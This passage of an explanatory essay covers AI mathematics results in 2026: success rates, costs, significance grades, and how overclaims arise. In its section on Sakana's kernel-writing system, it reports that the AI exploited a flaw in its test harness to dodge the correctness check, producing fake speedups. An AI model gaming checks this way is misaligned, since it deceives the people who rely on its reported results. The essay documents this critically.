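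The scores of zero are uncertain too. A model that could solve 3 percent of such problems would score zero on 68 of them about one time in eight. The interval for 0 out of 68 goes up to about 5 percent, which is higher than Astra's score.

The benchmark scores alone don't prove that Astra is better than any one of the others. For example, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got different results on two problems, and Astra did better on both. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance of both differences favoring Astra.

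The repeated attempts are much better evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models each tried once and failed. If all the models were equally good at this problem, six successes in ten attempts would all be Astra's only about once in 210 times. Problem 126 shows the same pattern with fewer attempts. The difference between Astra and the older models therefore looks real, at least on these two problems.

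The extra attempts also show that 3 percent is a poor guide to the chance of solving any particular problem. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved. If each attempt had had a 3 percent chance, about five should have succeeded, but none did. Astra solved two of the problems almost every time it tried and three some of the time, and it never solved the rest.

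For the same reason, a second run of the benchmark would probably produce two out of 68 again. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300. The wide interval instead estimates how Astra would do on a different 68 problems of similar difficulty. It relies on Bloom's list being like a random sample of such problems, but he chose his favorites.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The largest count so far comes from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given its internal model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3 percent. Counting manuscripts instead of groups would give 18 percent, but many of the problems have more than one manuscript.

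The 9.3 percent includes partial results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. Sixty-three percent is about 234 problems, so the rate for full solutions is roughly 6 percent.

On October 10, 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Counting only those would lower the rate to about 4 percent. This would undercount the correct results, because a proof can be correct without a Lean version. It may also include a few results that shouldn't count, since Kevin Buzzard later found that some of the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more formalizations as they became available.

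OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. After four days, people had thus found and reported faults in 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent of the total. This share may understate the error rate, because most of the manuscripts had probably had few careful readers by then. The notes released with the manuscripts, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

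Chance matters far less here than it did with 68 problems. The confidence interval for 372 out of 4,000 is about 8.4 to 10.2 percent, while the success rate ranges from 4 to 9 percent depending on whether partial results, full solutions or Lean proofs are counted.

Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3 percent is well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse, because a success rate also depends on the problems chosen. A company can lower its rate by trying harder problems or raise it by dropping the hopeless ones. The 45 percent can serve as the start of a trend only if the earlier problems were about as hard as the 4,000.

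The release also contains claimed proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important. OpenAI's success rate on these was 18 percent if it tried all 500, and higher if it tried fewer. Either way, the rate was at least as high as on the 4,000 as a whole. This is surprising because famous problems should be harder. Possible explanations are that famous problems come with decades of partial results for a model to build on, or that the AI ranking isn't very good.

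### A benchmark with a changing list

The record of Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is hard to turn into a percentage because both the list of problems and the meaning of "solved by AI" have changed. Otherwise the benchmark, in which a program checks each answer, should be an ideal source of base rates.

The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. By then Epoch AI had removed two problems for which AI had produced solutions, the hypergraph problem and another in March, because it judged neither significant enough. Removing solved problems lowers the success rate, and removing problems that a model can't succeed on raises it. Epoch also removed problems of the second kind, first the two with unreliable checking programs and later one whose counterexample might be too large to check. Each decision was reasonable, but percentages from February and October would refer to different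 lists.

Epoch estimates that some of the 50 problems are unsolvable in the required form, so even a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45 of them.

The number of problems AI is said to have solved depends on how solutions are labelled. On August 11, Epoch recorded the problem about the symmetry group M23 as solved by people, though the team had used AI heavily. One member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. At the time, Epoch counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's, so it didn't count this one.

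A day later, Epoch provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch said it would change the label if the three people turned out to have contributed significantly to the main ideas.

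In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. It relabeled several problems and suggested that anyone using only the labels "human" and "AI" count these as AI solutions. Relabeling can therefore raise the number of AI successes on the benchmark even when no new problems have been solved.

Epoch also stopped showing failed attempts on the website in June. Visitors can still see which problems AI has solved, but not how many attempts failed, a number that most announcements also omit.

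### What does a solution cost?

The calculation is simple:

cost per solution = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of problems solved

The cost of a solution has to include failed attempts because nobody knows beforehand which attempts will succeed. In the main FrontierMath Erdős test, 68 attempts at $300 each cost about $20,400. Astra solved two problems, so each solution cost about $10,200. Adamczewski and Bloom round this to $10,000 and call it modest for an important open problem. That seems fair, since a mathematician's salary for a few months would come to more.

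That figure is calculated as if every attempt had stopped on time. At Astra's actual prices, the run must have cost about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of its three solutions if problem 1 counts.

Including the extra attempts, the five solutions cost $220,000 in total, an average of $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. It did here, but the later solutions cost much more than the first two. One would expect this if a model quickly solves the problems within its reach and the rest of the money goes to problems it can't solve.

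Astra's 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, which is 2 percent of the total, and the other 98 percent went on failures. The cheapest success, a disproof of problem 74, cost $47. It would be true to report that AI had solved a famous problem for $47, but that would leave out the cost of the failures.

The cost of OpenAI's October results is less certain. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so the typical result probably had no large extra cost for teams of agents. But the three-hour average covers only the successes. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the same, the total would be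 between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The true figure could be higher because failed attempts often run longer, as in the Epoch test, where they continued until the money ran out.

These estimates are for a typical problem in the release, not the most famous ones. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof alone.

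Problems that people have already solved are far cheaper for AI to solve. In the October round of First Proof, whose questions all had unpublished human answers of at most 12 pages, GPT-6 Astra gave seven correct answers for a total of $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, a program that organizes Astra's work, got nine right for $1,888, or about $210 each (First Proof). The two extra correct answers added $1,852 to the cost, or $926 each.

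None of these figures includes people's time. First Proof's October round, for example, needed thirty experts for two days of grading.

### Why the rates don't form a trend line

It is tempting to put the main results in order of date and draw a line through them:

| System | Published | Problems | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Early 2026 | All 700 Erdős problems then marked open | A new answer to at least part of the intended question | 0.6% |
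| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | September 2026 | 68 that Bloom chose as hard and interesting | A Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model | October 2026 | About 4,000, from across mathematics | A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 6% |

A line through these success rates would go up, and AI was improving, but the slope wouldn't show how fast. The problems got much harder between the first row and the second. Aletheia's successes were mostly on questions that a specialist could have answered quickly, and Bloom deliberately excluded such questions, so the increase from 0.6 to 3 percent greatly understates the improvement. Between the second row and the third, the problems, the budget and the standard of proof all changed, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

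Even two runs on "all the open Erdős problems" wouldn't be comparable if they took place months apart, because by the second run earlier models and the people using them would already have solved many of the easiest problems. Bloom's site listed 483 problems as solved when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, and 565 by the end of August. A model no better than Aletheia would probably do worse today than Aletheia did in December 2025.

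GPT-6 Astra's success rate depends heavily on the problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems with known answers. Astra scored 70 percent in First Proof's October round and 3 percent on FrontierMath Erdős. The last score came from a pre-release version that had to write its proofs in Lean, but this can't account for most of the gap. An open problem, unlike one that somebody has already solved in 12 pages, may have no short solution and may need a 300-page theory that doesn't exist yet.

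Comparisons over time are more reliable when the list of problems stays the same. The 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős all lacked a known solution in August, and 17 had one by the end of October. Bloom had fixed the list in advance, so nobody could make progress look faster by adding problems that AI had just solved. AI had previously solved perhaps three to five problems of this quality in total, so 17 in two months is a large increase. People certainly tried harder and spent more in those months, so the increase doesn't measure how much the models improved.

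Every count also shows that most attempts at open problems fail. Someone who asks an AI to prove one particular conjecture will probably still be disappointed, but a company with 4,000 problems and a few million dollars can expect hundreds of results if it doesn't need any particular problem solved.

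## How high on the scale have AI results reached?

AI reached the top of the DeepMind scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In February, Feng and colleagues had left the top two rows of their grid empty. The first Level 3 result came in May, and several more followed over the summer.

The grades in this table are unofficial. They are based on Feng and colleagues' criteria and what is publicly known about each result. Level 3 here requires only that experts judge the work to meet the standard of the five leading journals, because journals have had little time to review any of it.

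| Result | Date | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May | A3 | Evidence of human guidance |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | July | A3 | Little is public about the prompting |
| OpenAI's ten results | August | A2 to A3 | Experts have not ranked the ten |
| Navier–Stokes | September | A3 | Level 4 if fame counts; C if staff supplied the strategy |
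| 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses refuted | October | C3 | A3 for the AI's original proof |
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function | October | A3 | Level 4 is defensible |
| Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals | October | A3, provisional | An error in either of two supporting papers |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | C4 | A4 if the human guidance was not essential |
| abc conjecture | December | None yet | Publication of the proof |

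### The first major advances

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was that n points in the plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. A3 is the natural grade because Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* and OpenAI reported no human mathematics in it.

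In July, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn one point into another. For example, one such function turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, some polynomial function must undo the original. A counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same point, so no function can undo it. Algebra software can check both properties.

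The mathematician Stephen Smale put this conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, which supports a Level 3. It was less famous outside its own area, and the theoretical computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote that he hadn't known about it until the disproof. The letter is harder to settle. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a joke that the summer's results began with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final". That description includes no mathematical contribution from the person, so an A seems likely. But a joke is weak evidence, and Alpöge is certainly capable of steering a model towards an idea.

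At the start of August, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI had chosen problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One was Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns how large a convex shape can be if its center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane the maximum area is 4.5, and Astra settled the question in every dimension. Astra also constructed a group that is not "sofic", which means that rearrangements of finite sets can't approximate it as closely as one likes. Until then, nobody knew whether such a group existed.

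Yuen had worked for years on one of the ten, which concerns games in which two players can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. If the players can't always win a single game, the problem is to determine how quickly their chances of winning every game fall as they play more games at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chances fall at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of games. Astra proved that they fall exponentially, which is much faster. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much success. He wrote that Astra's proof starts where his own paper left off and uses techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. He could not yet see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

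Opinions of the ten results differed. thezvi quotes Daniel Litt, who called them "a big deal", and Jared Lichtman of Stanford University, who thought it was hyperbole to speak of the most important day in the history of mathematics. Claude Fable 5 was far more generous, writing that any one of them could plausibly anchor a case for a Fields Medal. The human assessments are more credible, and they suggest that the best of the ten are at Level 3, while others may only be strong Level 2 papers.

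The A for these results has some unusual support. Within a day of the announcement, Alpöge had used Fable to solve five of the ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. He thought that only for Ehrhart's conjecture had the two models found essentially the same argument. A second model could therefore solve at least half of the problems without mathematical hints, although it helped that somebody already knew which problems to try.

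### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth. Under the official wording, an example in which the flow breaks down while an external force acts on it also counts as a solution. OpenAI announced such an example on September 8. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, with as many as 10,000 of them working on it. The result has a Lean proof.

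Solving a Millennium Prize problem may not be enough for Level 4. Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, says the result is technically impressive but adds little to our understanding of real fluids. The flows it constructs are extremely complicated and physically unrealistic, and he expects them to be highly unstable. Before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct one. He would much rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but an exceptional set of starting conditions, a question that remains far beyond both people and AI.

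Klainerman's criticism is about significance, which the number is meant to measure. Feng and colleagues give Wiles's and Perelman's proofs as examples of Level 4. Those proofs answered famous questions and also gave mathematicians powerful new methods. Level 3 therefore fits the Navier–Stokes result better, although anyone who puts more weight on the problem's fame could defend Level 4.

The grade depends on how the agents got their strategy. Tristan Buckmaster had been developing a related program with Alpöge and AI assistance. According to Klainerman, Buckmaster credits the ideas behind it to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The result keeps its A if OpenAI's agents found the relevant ideas in published papers by themselves, but drops to a C if staff told them which ideas to pursue.

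### Four major results in two days

On October 5, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two assumptions that computer scientists had used in many proofs that other problems are hard. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in an n-point network. The obvious methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and the assumptions were that no method could lower these exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

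In practice, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1 percent of the steps on a million numbers, even if each step takes no longer than before. But the result undermines every proof that relied on one of these assumptions, and that theoretical loss is large enough to justify a Level 3 by the standards of the field. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. That alone would earn an A, but the two authors then simplified and strengthened the proof. If the strengthening was essential to the published theorem, the paper is a C3.

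OpenAI's mass release followed on October 6. Its most striking result concerned the zeta function, whose important zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's 199-page proof excludes them from the regions where the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

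The new result limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, the result implies that the standard estimate of this count is off by at most about 10³⁵. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would lower that bound to about 10²⁰.

Leech and colleagues called the significance "unprecedented if true". They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari calling it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Level 4 is therefore defensible, though Level 3 is more cautious because the result was still an intermediate step towards the more famous theorem. The result came with a Lean proof of a statement only nine lines long. The A relies largely on OpenAI's own account, since the company published prompts for only ten of the results in the release.

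The same release included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These would be zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, extremely close to 1, as far as possible from where they should be. The zero-free strip rules them out too, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the result is significant in itself. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to prove it, found it more emotional in some ways than the larger theorem, "because it's what I really tried to do". This result also looks like an A3.

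Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure works for solutions in whole numbers, but the question for fractions stayed open. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for instance, has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5 and the fractional solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The usual plan was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, so that the 1970 result would carry over. Nobody could do this. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no procedure exists for fractions avoids that step.

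If the proof is right, it is a clear Level 3. But the proof depends on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. Nobody had confirmed either paper when Leech and colleagues wrote about the release on October 10, so the grade is provisional.

### Is the Riemann hypothesis C4 or A4?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to grade. The hypothesis had stood since 1859, many results in number theory assumed it, and it belongs with Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture. People had also agreed on its importance long before AI could attempt it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* introduces the proof as one of the biggest achievements of AI-assisted mathematics so far. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on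 AI risk, as saying that it was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

Anthropic's new bound on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis is a clear A. According to Anthropic, a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left all the mathematical choices to the model, so the staff member can't have supplied the key idea. Claude began by generating and trying 650 ideas. On August 12, just after the announcement, Howlett wrote that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

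Alpöge, by contrast, is a number theorist who had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis. The new proof traces back to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that a certain set of points can't be too large. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point in the set, just as x³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 0. A polynomial has only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for many of them, there can't be many points.

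The number of times over is called the multiplicity. Anything like it is hard to find for ordinary whole numbers, because it would require something like differentiating them. Alpöge says he recognized OpenAI's October proof about Landau–Siegel zeros as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. He had also been combining two ideas in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a situation that resembled that setting.

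Alpöge and Claude then turned to theta lifts, which convert one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain partly substitutes for extra multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens like it. He also admits that he has little mastery of the theory behind the later steps, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

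The result is a C4. Claude did nearly all of the mathematics by volume, but Level A requires that no person intervened in an essential way, and by Alpöge's account he supplied the line of attack and found the right setting for it. Those are mathematical ideas, and choosing them is much of what an expert does. A complete transcript could change the letter if it showed that Claude had found the approach before Alpöge suggested it, or would have reached it without his suggestions. His timeline of the work won't settle this, because Claude compiled it afterwards and Alpöge says that some of his descriptions merely paraphrase Claude's summaries.

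A later model may well prove the hypothesis from a one-line prompt. That would be good evidence of what the later model can do, but it wouldn't change the November proof's grade to A.

The proof's correctness is no longer in doubt, and people have begun to explain it. Rubinstein's guide now lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The shortened proof also comes in a longer edition of about 300,000 lines, meant to be more readable.

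### The abc announcement

On December 7, Alpöge announced another set of results, this time including the abc conjecture. He had worked on them with a colleague and, "heavily heavily", with Claude. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It limits how far c can exceed the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is less than c. Under the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, c is never more than some constant times the product raised to that exponent.

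鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, goes through the eight items on Alpöge's list. Alpöge's version of the abc conjecture gives an explicit formula for the constant. The list also includes an "effective" version of the Mordell conjecture. Gerd Faltings had already proved that the equations it covers have only finitely many solutions in fractions, but his proof gives no limit on their size, so nobody can be sure of having found them all. Alpöge's version gives a limit that a computer can calculate. Another item is Vojta's conjecture, which implies the abc conjecture.

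As of December 8, he had released only the statements. In the Lean files, the placeholder "sorry" stands in for every proof, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Litt expected the proofs shortly, and Alpöge said they would be out soon. His record makes that plausible. Still, the abc conjecture already has one disputed proof, announced by Shinichi Mochizuki in 2012, which leading mathematicians say has a gap. Several items on the new list would be candidates for Level 4, but they can't be graded until their proofs are published.

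### What the scale can't distinguish at the top

Of the six cells in the top two rows of the grid, A3, C3 and C4 now have at least one entry each. A4 would too under a generous reading of the Navier–Stokes result or the zero-free strip. The H column is less interesting here because a major theorem for which AI did only minor jobs is mainly a human achievement.

The pace of recent AI results makes Level 4 hard to apply, because it is defined as a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. Leech and colleagues considered at least three results in the October release to be at the level of a Fields Medal, and the Riemann proof came six weeks later. If the abc list holds up, mathematics will have had several generations' worth of landmarks in one autumn. The simplest fix is to read "once in a generation" as the rate at which people used to produce such results, so that a theorem keeps its grade however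 quickly AI produces the next one.

Level 3 is now as crowded as Level 2 was in February. It contains the best of the August results, the refutation of two standard assumptions in computer science, and a theorem about the zeta function that nobody thought could be proved without the full Riemann hypothesis. Three of the year's highest grades also went to overlapping results. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies the zero-free strip, which in turn implies that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Counting high grades would treat these as three separate advances.

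The number also doesn't measure whether people can read the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge originally said a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he had inflated the figure as a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. By contrast, Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a more elegant version of the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros through conversations with Astra, and Kevin Barreto used AI to shorten it to three pages. This difference in readability may matter more to a mathematician who wants to use the ideas than the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

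### New theory or known techniques?

Klainerman distinguishes three ways of settling a major conjecture: a new conceptual idea, a powerful extension of existing methods, or computation on a previously unreachable scale. A result reached in any of these ways could earn a grade of 3 or 4. He argued in October that AI had not yet shown that it could invent new concepts and theories. He thinks AI is particularly well suited to established fields, because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and built up many methods to combine.

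Most of the evidence up to October supports him. In May, AI-in-mathematics enthusiast François Charton, of the company Axiom, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Bloom said that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory "from whole cloth" would be a significant step forward. The paper on the zero-free strip introduces a new sieve, a tool for picking out primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

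In the three-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, Barreto said he was aiming for "more elementary classical machinery", and this made the proof shorter. Granville's generation already had the tools, so it seems to have been missing an idea rather than a theory. Finding an idea that experts had missed for decades is a great achievement, and it doesn't require a new concept.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both existed already, which suggests that the proof extends known methods. But it uses a chain whose length grows with the primes under study, which is so unusual that the label "known technique" seems incomplete. Alpöge also describes one of the ideas as new and shocking even in his simple setting. Nobody knows yet whether there is a general theory behind it. He expects others to simplify the argument massively, which should make it easier to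 see which parts are new.

The strongest candidate for new theory is in the December announcement. Alpöge wrote that the key thing they searched for and eventually found was "the right definition", after which everything was ready. Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a post quoted by Raw Story that if the results hold up, AI has moved on to "inventing the concepts that unlock whole families at once". Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, had predicted in July that AI would propose insightful definitions within a few years, and Klainerman had called his predictions irresponsible.

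Correct proofs alone wouldn't establish Buehler's conclusion, because it's unclear from Alpöge's announcement whether Claude, Alpöge or his colleague came up with the definition. One of the eight items is itself a proposed definition, for objects called absolute shtukas, and 鹭羽 notes that Alpöge is certain Peter Scholze and his collaborators came up with it first. Even if the definition came from Claude, its value as theory will depend on whether mathematicians find uses for it beyond the problems on the list.

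## How do overclaims arise?

An overclaim is a public statement that credits a result with more correctness, novelty, significance or autonomy than the evidence supports. The best-known overclaims began with a real result, such as a useful literature search or a slightly faster program, which somebody then overstated. Critics sometimes overreact and dismiss the part that was true.

### Ten problems that GPT-5 looked up

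A notorious false claim of novelty started with two accurate statements. On October 11, 2025, in a post quoted in Marcus's *Erdosgate*, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked that GPT-5 had solved an Erdős problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". Mark Sellke then reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. But when Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed on the news, he called the ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems".

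A problem can be "listed as open" on a website even if mathematicians have already solved it. Weil's statement that GPT-5 had "found solutions" was also ambiguous, because "found" can mean worked out or looked up. Bubeck used the same phrase in a post that about 100,000 people saw.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". In his reply, quoted in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Bloom explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers.

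The objections came within hours. The next day Bubeck deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him. Nobody Marcus knew believed this. Weil also deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Bubeck later explained that he had been excited about AI helping researchers navigate existing knowledge, not about AI making discoveries on its own. The October 11 post suggests that Bubeck did understand what GPT-5 had done, which makes his later wording harder to excuse, as The Decoder pointed out.

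### "Open for decades"

Weil's post also exaggerated the problems' significance. He wrote that they had "all been open for decades", which suggests that mathematicians had struggled with them all that time. But Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that several problems on the site had "looked too approachable" to be open, including problem 339, the first of the ten. He had seen conjectures similar to it before, so he asked ChatGPT whether anyone had published an answer.

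Even a problem that really is unsolved may be old only because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Tao warned of this after GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. This kind of overclaim is hard to correct because the stated age is usually right, and it is the reader who wrongly infers that the problem was hard.

### New to the database

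The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic compounds with very little human help. Software proposes a recipe, and robots mix the powders and heat them. AI then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which reveals a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays. If too little of the intended compound has formed, the system tries another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

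Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop of Princeton University saw his comments and suggested a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Their team's paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

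Much of the argument is about disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms randomly occupy the same set of positions. This randomness is difficult to calculate, so prediction software usually gives each element its own positions. The predicted ordered version then looks like a different material, even though the furnace may have produced the familiar disordered one. Researchers can't always tell the two apart with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

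The A-Lab team's definition of "new" made this mistake likely. A compound counted as new if the Materials Project database marked it as theoretical, meaning the main catalogue of known crystal structures didn't contain it. But the Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the catalogue is missing many of them. A well-known material could therefore pass as new once somebody had modelled it as an ordered structure.

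Gerbrand Ceder, one of the lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that a human could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the title.

The official correction appeared only in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, but its one-sentence summary still refers to "41 novel compounds".

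### Fast because it was wrong

A computer check can also produce an overclaim if it has a loophole. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that perform basic operations on Nvidia's chips. The system tried to make each kernel run as fast as possible, and the kernel had to give the same output as PyTorch, a standard software library.

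Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported Sakana AI's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations. The technical report, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), *The AI CUDA Engineer*, gave a median speedup of 1.34 times across all 250 tasks and 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the kernel at least matched PyTorch. Only certain operations reached 50 times or more, so the advertised range would have been misleading even if every measurement had been right.

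The most spectacular measurements were wrong. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found a problem, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, and Sakana had admitted it by February 24, four days after the date on the report. The system had found a flaw in the test's handling of memory that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, so a kernel could appear extremely fast without doing the calculation. Sakana apologized and promised revised results. It had already had a warning before the announcement, when it threw out some results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

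That September the company published a detailed account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system got an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were excluded. Some of these had outputs so small that rounding error could hide a wrong answer. In others the output hardly changed from one input to the next, so a kernel could pass without doing the general calculation. Cheating kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

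### Two days against ten years

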